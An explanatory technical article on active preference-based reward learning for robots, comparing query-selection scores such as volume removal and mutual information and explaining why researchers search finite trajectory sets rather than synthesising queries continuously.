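# Searching a finite set of trajectories for informative questions in preference-based robot learning

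## How a robot learns a reward from comparisons

In preference-based reward learning, a robot learns what a person wants it to do by showing them two ways of carrying out a task and asking which is better. From many such choices, a program estimates a reward function, which assigns every possible behaviour a number, higher for behaviour the person likes more. The robot can then plan in situations the comparisons didn't cover by looking for the behaviour with the highest number. In the active form of the method, the program also chooses which two behaviours to show next. Much of the robotics work on the active form builds on *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017).

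A person could instead demonstrate the task. Sadigh and colleagues pointed out that people struggle to demonstrate some things, such as moving an arm with many joints or driving aggressively, and find it just as hard to say how many points an action deserves. Bıyık's doctoral thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), cites evidence that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do, so even a skilled demonstration can mislead the robot. Bıyık also ran a study in which 15 people trained a robot arm twice, once with five demonstrations given by keyboard and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They judged that the arm did the task better with the second method and preferred training it that way, but they did not find it easier.

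### What one answer is worth

Suppose a person watches two clips of a car approaching an intersection. The car speeds up in one and slows down in the other, and the person says which they prefer. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) use this example in *APReL*, which describes a software library for this kind of learning, to point out that the answer carries at most one bit of information.

A bit is the information in the toss of a fair coin. A choice between two clips has two outcomes, so it gives the robot at most one bit, and less when one outcome was already more likely. If the robot already assigned a 90 per cent probability to the person preferring slowing down, the answer provides 0.47 bits on average. A demonstration, by contrast, shows what the person would do at every time step. Twenty perfectly chosen and perfectly answered comparisons could single out one possibility in about a million,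 but the robot has to learn several continuous numbers. Badly chosen questions can provide almost no information, so researchers put effort into choosing them.

### The reward and the response

A trajectory, written ξ, is a sequence of robot states and actions that the person sees as one behaviour. The program does not compare trajectories frame by frame. It summarises each one as a vector of trajectory features, Φ(ξ), which a designer usually chooses by hand. In a driving simulator that recurs throughout this literature there are four: the car's distance from the centre of its lane, its speed, its heading angle and its smallest distance to another vehicle. The reward is then a weighted sum of the features:

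R(ξ) = w·Φ(ξ)

The robot has to learn the reward weights w. Someone who cares mostly about clearance has a large weight on the distance to other vehicles, and someone in a hurry has a large weight on speed.

Each query shows a person two trajectories, A and B. The difference in their rewards is w·Φ(A) − w·Φ(B), which equals w·ψ, where ψ = Φ(A) − Φ(B) is the feature difference. A perfectly consistent person prefers A exactly when w·ψ is positive. The weights for which w·ψ = 0 form a flat boundary through the origin of the weight space, perpendicular to ψ, and the person's answer shows which side w is on. Two queries with the same ψ are therefore equivalent in this model, even if the clips look different.

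Real people are not perfectly consistent, least of all when two options are nearly as good as each other. The usual remedy is the softmax model, which Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, write for two trajectories in a form equivalent to:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·ψ))

When w·ψ is 0, the model gives the person a 50 per cent chance of picking A. At 3 the chance is about 95 per cent, and at −3 it is about 5 per cent. Under this model, mistakes become less likely as the difference in reward between the two options grows.

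Multiplying w by a positive constant doesn't change any noise-free preference, so Bıyık and Sadigh restrict w to vectors of length at most 1. Under the softmax model, however, a longer w also makes the modelled person more likely to choose the trajectory with the higher reward. The bound on length therefore limits how reliable that person can be, unless the designer adds a separate multiplier for reliability, as Bıyık does in his thesis, where he calls it the rationality coefficient.

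Some versions let the person answer "about equal". *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) does this with one extra number δ, the smallest difference a person can perceive. The probability of picking A becomes 1/(1 + exp(δ − w·ψ)), the probability of picking B is the same formula with A and B swapped, and "about equal" gets the remaining probability. When δ = 0, "about equal" has zero probability and the model is the same as the original. In the paper's simulations, offering this option reduced the number of wrong answers.

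### Updating the belief

Rather than keep a single best guess at w, the program keeps a belief, in the technical sense of a probability distribution over all the weight vectors that are still possible. Before the first question the belief is typically uniform over the vectors of length at most 1. After each answer, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

p(w | answer) ∝ P(answer | w) · p(w)

The program multiplies the old probability of each weight vector by the probability that a person with those weights would have given this answer, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. For a series of answers, it multiplies in one factor per answer. That step assumes that each answer depends only on w and the current query, not on what the person saw earlier.

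Suppose there are two features, speed and clearance, and only two possible people: a hurried one with w = (1, 0) and a cautious one with w = (0, 1), equally likely at the start. Trajectory A is faster than B by 3 units and has 3 units less clearance, so ψ = (3, −3). The hurried person picks A with probability 0.95, and the cautious one with probability 0.05. If the answer is A, the belief in the hurried person rises from 0.50 to 0.95. If the trajectories differed by only half a unit in each feature, the same answer would raise it to 0.62. Neither answer rules out either person, so the belief can recover if an answer was mistaken.

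With real weight vectors there are infinitely many candidates, and after a few answers the belief is a product of many softmax factors over a ball in several dimensions. Its shape has no convenient formula, and neither do the averages the program needs. Bıyık and Sadigh therefore represent the belief by posterior samples, which are M weight vectors drawn at random so that likely regions contain many of them and unlikely regions few. They draw 1,000 with an adaptive Metropolis algorithm. A Metropolis algorithm moves through the space by proposing small steps. It always accepts a step to a more probable vector and sometimes accepts a step to a less probable one, depending on the ratio of the two probabilities. Because the algorithm uses only ratios of probabilities, the program never has to compute the rescaling constant in Bayes' rule. The program can then approximate an average over the belief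 by averaging over the M samples, with an error that shrinks as M grows.

### Choosing the question

In active learning, the program repeatedly chooses a query, asks it, and updates its belief. Ideally, it would plan the whole series of queries at once, because the value of each depends on the ones that follow. That problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves it efficiently in general, so the methods in this field are greedy. They pick the query that looks best for the next update alone.

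"Looks best" requires a score, and the score by which a program ranks queries before asking one is its acquisition function. Sadigh and colleagues used volume removal, which measures how much unnormalised belief an answer removes in the worse of the two cases. *Asking Easy Questions* put mutual information in its place. Mutual information is the expected fall in uncertainty about w once the answer is known, with uncertainty measured as entropy, the standard measure in bits. Written that way it is awkward to compute, because it requires the entropy of a complicated distribution over weights, once for each possible answer. But mutual information is symmetric. What the answer tells about w equals what w tells about the answer, and so the same quantity is also

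mutual information = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

where H stands for entropy. Both terms now concern a choice between two options, which is easy to handle. For each posterior sample the program computes the probability that a person with those weights picks A. The entropy of the average of these probabilities gives the first term, and the average of their separate entropies gives the second.

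The first term is high when the robot cannot predict the answer. Subtracting the second favours questions that the person, whoever they turn out to be, can answer reliably. The hurried and the cautious person from the toy case show how the two terms work against each other:

| Query | ψ (speed, clearance) | P(A), hurried | P(A), cautious | H(answer) | Average H(answer given w) | Mutual information |
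|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical trajectories | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| A slightly faster, slightly less clearance | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.62 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| A much faster, much less clearance | (3, −3) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| A much faster, much more clearance | (3, 3) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.00 |

A score based only on unpredictability would rate the first three queries equally, although one of them shows the same trajectory twice. The last query is easy to answer but gives no information, because both people would answer it the same way. Only the query with the large trade-off between speed and clearance is both hard to predict and easy to answer. It yields less than one bit because each person answers incorrectly about one time in twenty.

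Bıyık, Palan and colleagues give an everyday example in which a robot must learn how fast to reach for a plate, knowing only that the right speed is between 0 and 10 metres per second. Asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second would cut the range in half, and a correct answer would give one full bit of information, but nobody can see the difference between those speeds. In their user studies, 15 participants in two simulations and 12 with a physical robot each answered 30 questions, half chosen by volume removal and half by mutual information. Participants rated the mutual-information questions as easier in every setting.

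"Easy" still means easy according to the softmax model, and the researchers name that model's accuracy as a limit of their approach. Two clips can differ greatly in reward and still be hard to judge, for instance because they differ in every feature at once. Bıyık and colleagues partly address this by letting the designer subtract a cost from each query's mutual information. One cost they tried favours queries in which a single feature differs much more than the rest. Subtracting a cost also provides a stopping rule, since the robot should stop asking once even the best query's cost exceeds the information it is expected to provide.

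*Asking Easy Questions* contains a proof that the greedy choice loses only a bounded amount compared with a perfectly planned series of questions. But Bıyık wrote in his thesis three years later that mutual information carries no such guarantee, because it is submodular but not adaptive submodular. Submodularity means that a question adds less the more questions are asked with it. Adaptive submodularity requires this to be true whatever answers have come in, which is not always the case for mutual information. The case for the greedy loop therefore rests on how well it performs in experiments.

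### Measuring what the robot has learned

In a simulation the experimenter picks the true weights, lets a program answer the queries according to the softmax model, and can then check how close the estimate comes. The usual measure is alignment, the cosine of the angle between the true and the estimated weights:

alignment = (w_true · ŵ) / (‖w_true‖ ‖ŵ‖)

A value of 1 means that the two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths cancel, which is appropriate because length does not affect the ranking of trajectories. Bıyık and Sadigh use the mean of the belief as the estimate ŵ. The 2019 paper and the thesis instead compute the cosine for each posterior sample and average the results. This gives a lower figure while the belief is still spread out, so alignment values from different papers are not always comparable.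 Alignment cannot be computed for real people because their w_true is unknown. It also does not directly measure how well the robot behaves.

### What the model takes for granted

Three of the assumptions above are made for convenience: the designer knows the right features, the reward is linear in them, and the person's preferences stay the same throughout the questions. Linearity is slightly less restrictive than it sounds, because a feature can be any function of the whole trajectory, but it still demands a lot of the designer, who has to choose those features. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, call linearity highly restrictive and give the example of a robot that plays a kind of mini-golf with eight targets. A linear reward needs several features to express any ranking of the targets, for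 example the distance to each one, while a nonlinear reward needs only the speed and angle of the shot.

The main alternatives are Gaussian processes, which place a probability distribution directly over reward functions, and neural networks, which the same researchers say typically need tens of thousands of queries. Standard neural network training also produces a single estimate rather than the belief needed to compute mutual information. Other extensions handle preferences that change over time and answers pooled from people who want different things.

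Researchers still use linear rewards largely because they take little computation. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, note that a Gaussian process has to be sampled many times for each trajectory considered. With a linear reward, the program draws its weight vectors once per round and can use them to score any number of trajectories, using a few multiplications for each.

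## Searching over all possible trajectories, and why it is hard

Scoring one query takes little computation when the reward is linear. Finding the best query is harder because a car's steering and acceleration can take any value within a range, so there are infinitely many possible trajectories. In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues used query synthesis, which computes a query instead of picking one from a list. Their program adjusts the controls of both trajectories in the query until no small change improves its score.

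### The variables and the solver

The two trajectories in a synthesised query share a scenario, which consists of the initial state x⁰ and the actions u_R of all other agents. In driving, the scenario fixes where every car starts and what the other cars do. Only the controls of the car that the person is judging differ, and these form two sequences, u_A and u_B. The program looks for the values of all four variables that solve

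max over x⁰, u_R, u_A, u_B of min{E[1 − p(I|w)], E[1 − p(−I|w)]}

Here I is one of the two answers, −I is the other, and E is the average over the current belief about w. The trajectories must also obey the physics of the system. In the driving simulator that Bıyık and colleagues used in 2019, each trajectory consists of five steering values and five acceleration values, so u_A and u_B alone contain 20 numbers.

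*Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, Sadigh's doctoral thesis (2017), describes the method in detail and explains why a gradient-based solver can handle the problem. Once the average over the belief is approximated with an average over posterior samples, the score can be differentiated with respect to ψ, and ψ with respect to the starting state and the controls. The program can therefore calculate how a slight change in any of these quantities would affect the score. A quasi-Newton method uses this gradient to choose a direction, estimates the curvature from how the gradient changes between steps, and keeps increasing the score until the gradient is close to zero.

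### What volume removal measures

The "volume" in volume removal is the total probability in the belief before rescaling. When the person gives answer I, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of every weight vector w by p(I|w), which is less than 1, so the total falls from 1 to E[p(I|w)], a removal of E[1 − p(I|w)]. Because the answer isn't known in advance, the program scores each query by the smaller of its two possible removals and chooses the query with the highest score.

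A step in one of Sadigh's proofs gives a simpler reading. E[p(I|w)] is the probability that the program itself assigns to answer I, so the volume that one answer removes equals the probability of the other answer. The objective reduces to

min{P(A preferred), P(B preferred)}

which is highest, at 1/2, when the program considers both answers equally likely. The entropy H(answer) rises and falls with the same quantity. Volume removal therefore ranks two-trajectory queries exactly as the first term of mutual information would by itself, and leaves out the second term, which accounts for how uncertain the person would be.

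Sadigh also proved that the greedy loop removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best possible strategy if it may ask ln(1/ε) times as many questions. With about three times as many questions, for example, it removes at least 95 per cent as much volume. The proof ignores sampling error and assumes that the solver finds the best query each time.

In simulated driving with five features, the method's synthesised queries brought the estimate closer to the true weights than two alternatives did. The first alternative drew a scenario at random, drew two weight vectors from the belief, and showed the best trajectory for each vector. The second also used volume removal but searched a sampled set of queries. A paired t-test against the second gave t(1999) = 35.39, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but this statistic does not measure how large the gain was.

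Sadigh then let the programs choose the feature difference ψ directly, without having to find trajectories that would produce it, and synthesis no longer had any advantage. She explains that a finite sample covers the much smaller space of feature differences well, and that a search through a list cannot get stuck at a local optimum. Synthesis therefore did better in the driving test because the space of trajectories is hard to cover with samples, and a better sample might have reduced its advantage.

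### Why researchers moved to finite sets

A year later, Bıyık and Sadigh replaced the continuous search with a search through sampled queries. Four objections to continuous search appear in this work or follow from it, and some are better supported than others.

The problem is non-convex, so the score can have many peaks. A quasi-Newton method climbs whichever peak its starting point leads to, which may be a low one, as Sadigh's thesis acknowledges. Bıyık and Sadigh found some support for this concern when they compared one-at-a-time continuous search with batches of ten queries chosen from a sampled set. In an artificial task where the controls were themselves the features, continuous search learned more per question than any batch method. But it did poorly in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing simulation, and in Tosser, in which a robot throws an object towards baskets, even though it updated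 its belief after every answer and the batch methods updated only after every ten. Bıyık and Sadigh suspect that continuous search got stuck at low peaks, or local optima, but they did not test that explanation separately.

Waiting time is better documented. The person waits while the program draws posterior samples and solves the optimisation. Bıyık and Sadigh measured an average of 79 seconds per query in the driving simulator and 189 seconds for a simulated swimming robot. At those speeds, a person answering 30 questions would wait about 40 minutes for the driving simulator and more than an hour and a half for the swimming robot. Their batch methods took 4 to 6 seconds per query.

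However, this comparison overstates the benefit of the finite set, because the batch methods used trajectories sampled in advance and spread the time spent on posterior sampling over ten questions. Bıyık and Sadigh concede that this may bias the times, but they argue that a program can generate the samples in parallel. They add that asking one question at a time would remain slow even with a prepared set, because the posterior sampling and the search would still run for every question. It is unclear how much of the time saved came from the finite set alone.

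The third objection is that a solver looking for several good queries may return nearly the same one several times, because a small change in the controls changes the score only slightly. Bıyık and Sadigh raised this problem for batches, where the program has to choose ten queries before it receives any answers. The problem is less serious when the program asks one query at a time. An answer that provides any information about w also makes the same answer more likely if the query is repeated, so the repeated query scores lower under volume removal and the solver is less likely to choose it.

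There is less evidence that synthesised trajectories look unrealistic. The optimisation requires them to be physically possible, but not to resemble anything a driver would do. Bıyık and Sadigh say they held the other agents' actions fixed to get more realistic trajectories, but they report no measurement of realism. Using a finite set does not guarantee realism either, since the set that Bıyık and colleagues searched in 2019 came from uniformly random controls. Synthesis is also partly meant to produce unusual situations. Sadigh argues that it can present people with a choice between two bad outcomes, which recorded driving data would hardly ever contain.

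### The trivial query

All four objections concern the search, but the score itself has a more basic defect. Bıyık and colleagues showed in *Asking Easy Questions* that a query comparing a trajectory with itself gets the highest possible score. For such a query, ψ = 0, so the softmax model gives p = 1/2 for every w, and both expectations in the objective equal 1/2. No query can score higher, because the two answer probabilities sum to 1 and the smaller can't exceed 1/2.

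The proof covers queries with any number K of trajectories. It uses the expected volume removed, which equals 1 − ΣP(q)², where P(q) is the probability that the program assigns to answer q. Probabilities that sum to 1 have the smallest sum of squares when they are all equal, so the expected volume removed is at most 1 − 1/K. A query made of K identical trajectories reaches that limit. With K = 2, the expected volume removed ranks queries in the same order as the max-min version.

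The person is equally likely to give either answer to such a query. Either answer multiplies the probability of every weight vector by 1/2, so rescaling returns the belief to what it was before. The same query is then again the best available, and a program with a perfect solver could keep asking it forever. After ten questions it would have removed more than 99.9 per cent of the volume without learning anything. It would still satisfy Sadigh's guarantee in full, because the guarantee concerns only the volume removed.

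The two terms of mutual information cancel for the trivial query, so it scores zero, the lowest possible value. Bıyık and colleagues note that the two scores take the same order of time to compute, so this correction adds practically no computation.

Bıyık and colleagues argue that volume removal worked because its optimization problem is non-convex. The solver stopped at local optima, which were often more informative than the global optimum, so a better solver could have produced worse questions. This also makes the earlier results for Lunar Lander and Tosser harder to interpret. Continuous search can reach identical or nearly identical pairs that a random sample is unlikely to contain, so the poor performance may have come from a solver that failed to find the optimum or from one that got too close to it.

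### Near-identical pairs

A program that searches a set of distinct trajectories and never pairs one with itself cannot ask the trivial query, but it can still ask questions that are almost as bad. The softmax curve is nowhere steeper than 1/4 and w has length at most 1, so P(A preferred) differs from 1/2 by at most ‖ψ‖/4. A pair with ‖ψ‖ = 0.04 therefore scores at least 0.49 out of a maximum of 0.50 under volume removal, whatever the current belief about w, yet it yields at most 0.0004 bits. Adding trajectories to the set tends to make this worse, because it creates more pairs with tiny differences.

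The hurried and the cautious person from the earlier example show how this affects the choice of the next question. Before any answer, every query in the table below has a volume-removal score of 0.50. The program asks the one with the large trade-off, the person picks A, and the belief in the hurried person rises to 0.95. The scores for the next question are then as follows:

| Next query | ψ (speed, clearance) | Volume removal | Mutual information (bits) |
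|---|---|---|---|
| Identical trajectories | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| A slightly faster, slightly less clearance | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| A much faster, much less clearance | (3, −3) | 0.09 | 0.16 |

The two scores rank the queries in opposite orders. If the program excludes the identical pair, volume removal selects the nearly identical pair next. The example exaggerates the danger, because a real candidate set usually also contains clearly different trajectories that divide the belief roughly evenly. Volume removal scores those just as highly but does not favor them.

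Bıyık and colleagues chose questions from a finite set of 500,000 and asked participants after each one whether they could tell the two options apart. Choosing questions by volume removal produced several pairs per person that participants could not distinguish. Mutual information largely avoided such pairs, and the difference was statistically significant in the driving and tossing simulations. At the end of these two tasks, participants also compared two trajectories, each optimised for the reward learned with one of the methods, and preferred the one from mutual information.

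With an "about equal" answer available, the trivial query of two identical trajectories is no longer a global optimum, because the person will often choose that answer and the three answers are no longer equally likely. But the query still scores close to the maximum: with δ = 1, the setting that Bıyık and colleagues used, its expected removal is 0.64, against a ceiling of 0.67. In their simulations of four tasks with 100 randomly drawn reward functions, learning was faster with mutual information than with expected removal, both with and without the extra answer.

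To check whether the finite set was responsible, Bıyık and colleagues repeated the comparison in three of the four tasks, using continuous optimisation over the controls. Mutual information again did better than volume removal, so the fault was in volume removal's score.

Changing the score does not make the search any easier. An informative query (A, B) has the same mutual information as its mirror image (B, A). If every control is set to the average of its values in A and B, the resulting query is halfway between the two and consists of identical trajectories, so its mutual information is zero. The score therefore falls and rises again between any informative query and its mirror image, which means the problem remains non-convex. The search also still takes a long time to compute. Bıyık and colleagues left one task, with the Fetch robot arm, out of the continuous comparison because each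 trajectory involves 19 successive control inputs and the optimisation would have taken prohibitively long. They compared the two scores for that robot only on the finite set.

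## Searching a finite candidate set instead

A program can start from a finite list of trajectories and score every pair in it, instead of adjusting controls until the score stops rising. This finds the best query in the list, which may not be the best possible. Bıyık and colleagues call this idea "optimize-over-a-trajectory-set", describe it as widely used, and made it the search method of their APReL library.

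### The procedure

With N candidate trajectories and M posterior samples, the search runs as follows:

1. Prepare the N trajectories, for example by feeding random controls to a simulator.
2. Compute the features Φ(ξ) of each trajectory and store them.
3. Draw M weight vectors from the current belief about w.
4. Use those M vectors to compute the acquisition function for every admissible query.
5. Show the person the query with the highest score and record the answer.
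6. Update the belief with Bayes' rule and return to step 3, until the program has asked its quota of questions or a stopping rule ends the session.

Steps 1 and 2 happen only once. A trajectory's features do not depend on w, so the stored values can be reused for every question and every person. Bıyık and Sadigh computed their feature differences once and reused them in every round and every experiment.

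For mutual information, the score in step 4 is a plain sum, which Bıyık and colleagues derived in *Asking Easy Questions*. In slightly different notation it is

score(Q) = (1/M) Σ_w Σ_q P(q | Q, w) · log₂[ P(q | Q, w) / P̄(q | Q) ]

Here q runs over the possible answers, w runs over the M posterior samples, and P̄(q | Q) is the average of P(q | Q, w) over those samples. The score equals the entropy of the answer minus its average entropy given w. A weight vector raises the score only if its prediction differs from the average. When all the vectors make the same prediction, every logarithm is zero.

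The procedure doesn't require derivatives, so the features can be discontinuous, like a count of collisions, and the trajectories can be recordings of a real robot that has no simulator. The reward doesn't have to be linear either, as long as the program can draw samples from its belief about the reward. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) presents a way to draw such samples for neural-network rewards, so that a program can choose queries by the same mutual information. However, step 4 then has to run every sampled network on the trajectories.

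The designer decides which pairs count as "admissible" in step 4. The program skips pairs of a trajectory with itself and scores A–B and B–A only once. The two clips should also be comparable. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) assumes that both trajectories in a query start from the same initial state, so a designer with trajectories from several scenarios should pair them only within a scenario. This can greatly reduce the number of pairs to search. For example, 1,000 trajectories split evenly among ten scenarios form 49,500 admissible pairs, about a tenth as many as without the restriction.

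### Candidate sets and query pools

A set of N candidate trajectories forms N(N−1)/2 pairs, or 499,500 when N is 1,000. A query pool instead consists of K pairs assembled in advance. Bıyık and Sadigh sampled a pool of K = 500,000 pairs.

These two cases offer almost the same number of possible questions but use very different numbers of trajectories. If each pair in the pool consists of two freshly sampled trajectories, the pool contains a million trajectories, each used in one question. The candidate set contains 1,000 trajectories, and each appears in 999 questions. At one second per simulation, the candidate set would take 17 minutes to prepare and the pool more than 11 days, although many computers could share the work.

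The pool's advantage is that it offers more variety. The feature differences in a candidate set are not independent, because the difference between A and C is always the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. If all 1,000 trajectories have nearly the same average speed, then none of the 499,500 pairs can be used to learn much about how the person values speed. A pool built from a million separate samples is less likely to have such a gap, provided that the sampling method produces different speeds. Each pair in a pool can also have its own scenario.

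Once built, a candidate set is more flexible than a pool that stores only the feature differences, because the program can regroup its trajectories into threes or fours and look up which trajectory is best for a given w.

Researchers use the word "pool" inconsistently. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) uses it for a collection of single trajectories that a planner tried while looking for good actions. The program then finds the pairs of these trajectories with the highest mutual information, so the collection is a candidate set in the terms used here.

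### One search by hand

Three trajectories and two possible people are enough to illustrate a complete search. The features are again speed and clearance. The two posterior samples, which are equally likely, are the hurried person, w = (1, 0), and the cautious person, w = (0, 1).

| Trajectory | Features (speed, clearance) | Reward, hurried | Reward, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
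| B | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| C | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 |

Take A against B first. For the hurried person the difference in reward is 2, so the softmax model gives P(A) = 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.881. For the cautious person the difference is −2 and P(A) is 0.119. The average of the two is 0.500, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each person is much more predictable than that:

−0.881 · log₂ 0.881 − 0.119 · log₂ 0.119 = 0.161 + 0.366 = 0.527 bits

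The mutual information of A–B is therefore 1 − 0.527 = 0.473 bits.

When A is compared with C, the hurried person gets a reward of 2 from both and chooses at random, so the entropy is 1 bit. The cautious person gets 0 from A and 2 from C, so P(A) is 0.119 and the entropy is 0.527 bits, as before. The average P(A) is (0.500 + 0.119)/2 = 0.310, which has an entropy of 0.893 bits. The average of the two people's entropies is (1 + 0.527)/2 = 0.764 bits. The difference is 0.129 bits. The calculation for B against C is the same with the two people swapped.

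| Query | P(first option), hurried | P(first option), cautious | H(answer) | Average H(answer given w) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.881 | 0.119 | 1.000 | 0.527 | 0.473 |
| A–C | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.893 | 0.764 | 0.129 |
| B–C | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.893 | 0.764 | 0.129 |

The program asks A–B. Suppose the person picks A. The program's belief that the person is hurried rises from 0.500 to 0.881, and it scores all three pairs again. A–B now yields 0.21 bits, B–C 0.06 and A–C 0.05, so the best question is the one the person has just answered.

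Repeating the question makes sense under the model, because the first answer might have been a mistake and the model treats a second answer as an independent draw with the same odds. A second A would raise the belief in the hurried person to 0.98. But someone who sees the same two clips twice in a row will probably repeat the first answer, and the program would then become more certain without having learned anything. A designer can prevent this by banning past queries. The program then moves on to B–C and gets less than a third of the information it expected from the repeat. In a set of three trajectories, the good questions run out after one round. Larger sets last longer, but they can contain several pairs with almost the same feature difference, which a ban on exact repeats doesn't exclude.

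### How the work grows

In each round, the program computes one probability for each pair under each posterior sample. With 499,500 pairs and 1,000 samples, that is about 500 million probabilities per question. Bıyık and Sadigh note that the computing time grows linearly with the number of pairs K. It therefore grows with the square of the number of trajectories, so doubling the trajectories makes the search take four times as long. The time needed to draw the posterior samples doesn't depend on the size of the set.

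With a candidate set, the program can save some computation by first computing the reward of every trajectory under every sampled weight vector. For 1,000 trajectories and 1,000 weight vectors, this takes a million products w·Φ(ξ). The reward difference for any pair under each weight vector is then a single subtraction. For a pool of 500,000 separate pairs, the program has to compute w·ψ 500 million times. In both cases, it still has to turn 500 million reward differences into probabilities.

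The number of possible queries grows quickly with the number of trajectories in each query. A hundred trajectories form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 groups of three and 3,921,225 groups of four. APReL also lets the person rank all the trajectories in a query, and four trajectories have 24 possible rankings. Scoring every group of four then requires about 94 million probabilities for each posterior sample, compared with 9,900 for both answers to every pair. A full ranking of four can provide up to 4.6 bits, compared with 1 bit for a pair, so larger queries may still be worthwhile if they let the person answer fewer of them. But exhaustive search soon becomes impossible. A thousand trajectories form about 41 billion groups of four, so a program could score only a sample of them, which amounts to using a query pool again. The number of combinations grows similarly when a program chooses several queries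 at once, before any answers arrive.

### The set as a stand-in for a planner

In the example above, C is at least as good as A and B for both people, so a robot that only had to pick one of the three could choose C without asking anything. Mutual information still favours a question about A and B, because it rewards learning w whether or not the robot's behaviour depends on it. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal et al., 2024) makes the general objection that many different weights can lead to the same best trajectory, so questions that distinguish between them are wasted if the aim is to find that trajectory.

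Some acquisition functions avoid this by working in the opposite order. They pick weight vectors first and then show the person the best trajectory for each. In the maximum-regret method of Wilde, Kulić and Smith, the program considers two weight vectors w_a and w_b, with best trajectories ξ_a and ξ_b, and computes

[R_a(ξ_a) − R_a(ξ_b)] + [R_b(ξ_b) − R_b(ξ_a)]

where R_a and R_b are the rewards under the two vectors. The first bracket is what a person with weights w_a loses if the robot acts on w_b, and the second is the loss the other way round. The program multiplies the sum by the probabilities of the two vectors and asks about the pair with the largest product. The disagreement method of Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer instead looks for two vectors that are both likely and that disagree strongly by a chosen measure. Thompson sampling, which Tucker and colleagues applied to this problem,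 draws the vectors at random from the belief.

Optimised trajectories also have an advantage for the person judging them. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021), Katz and colleagues show people trajectories that are each optimal for some sampled weight vector, because they expect these to look more realistic. The paper includes a driving query chosen for its information gain, in which one car leaves the road and backs up to the latitude it started from. The query illustrates how a question can be informative about w and still show behaviour that no driver would consider, though it is an example rather than a measurement.

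All of these methods need a planner, a program that computes the best trajectory for a given reward. Ellis and colleagues identify this as the practical problem with maximum regret, because the planner has to work for any reward the method proposes. APReL instead searches the candidate set for the trajectory with the highest w·Φ(ξ) for a given weight vector w, although users can supply a real planner. The search adds almost no computation, because the million products that give the rewards of 1,000 trajectories under 1,000 posterior samples also show which trajectory is best for each sample.

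The lookup can only return trajectories in the set, so the regret sum can be too high or too low. Suppose the set contains only A = (2, 0) and B = (0, 2). The lookup returns A for the hurried person and B for the cautious one, and the regret sum is (2 − 0) + (2 − 0) = 4. If the robot can also produce D = (3, 3), a real planner would return D for both people, and the sum would be 0. Without D in the set, the program asks the person about a trade-off that the robot doesn't have to make.

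Now suppose the set contains A, B and D, but the robot could also produce (6, 0) and (0, 6). A real planner would return those two, giving a regret sum of 12 and a question well worth asking. The lookup returns D for both people, so the program treats the difference between them as unimportant, and any question it did ask about them would compare D with itself.

Mutual information is less affected by this problem because computing it doesn't require a best trajectory. If a trajectory is missing from the set, the program loses the queries that would have included it, but the scores of the other queries stay the same. With maximum regret, a missing trajectory can change the score of a pair of weight vectors, and therefore which question the program chooses.

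One way to combine the two approaches is to generate the candidates with a planner. *CRED* (2026) samples weight vectors from the belief, keeps a varied subset, and computes a trajectory for each with reinforcement learning or a trajectory optimiser. It then scores all pairs by information gain and asks about the highest-scoring pair. Every candidate is therefore a good trajectory for someone with plausible preferences, but the planner has to run again for each new set. Keeping ten weight vectors would require ten planning runs and produce only 45 pairs.

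Ellis and colleagues propose another method that focuses on behaviour but doesn't require a best trajectory. Their program chooses questions whose answers should leave the remaining plausible rewards in the closest agreement. One version measures agreement by comparing how strongly two reward functions favour each trajectory in a finite list. Unlike the candidate set, which supplies the questions, this list is used to compare rewards, so its trajectories should resemble those the robot will meet in use, even if the questions come from a simulator. Across their experiments, they report improvements of up to 85 per cent over mutual information in learning rewards that transfer to new settings. This version still depends on a finite set, because it cannot distinguish two rewards that differ only on trajectories outside the list.

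### Ten random trajectories in Mountain Car

APReL's *Example* describes a complete run on a very small set. The task is Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which a car must first back up to reach a flag on a hill. The program generated ten random trajectories of at most 300 time steps, which form 45 pairs. It described each trajectory by three features: the car's lowest position, its highest position, and its average speed. The feature function subtracts a mean from each feature and divides the result by a standard deviation, both estimated beforehand from random trajectories, so a weight refers to a typical amount of variation rather than the feature's original unit.

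A person then answered ten questions that the program chose by mutual information, preferring the first trajectory in eight of them and the second in two. In the first question, the person preferred the trajectory in which the car came closer to the flag, although it did not reach it. After the tenth answer, the estimated weights were −0.285 for the lowest position, 0.729 for the highest position and 0.622 for average speed. The developers then trained a policy on the reward defined by these weights, and the car reached the flag. They used Soft Actor-Critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that is not part of APReL.

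The person had tried only to get the car as far forward as possible. If that was all they cared about, the true weights would be (0, 1, 0), and the alignment of the estimate would be only 0.73. The developers attribute the other two weights to correlations between the features, because a car that gets far forward has usually backed up a long way and driven fast. The reward therefore also favours backing up and driving fast, and the trained car backs up as far as it can. This does no harm in Mountain Car, where backing up helps. In a task where the correlated behaviour was harmful, the same kind of error could make a robot do something nobody asked for.

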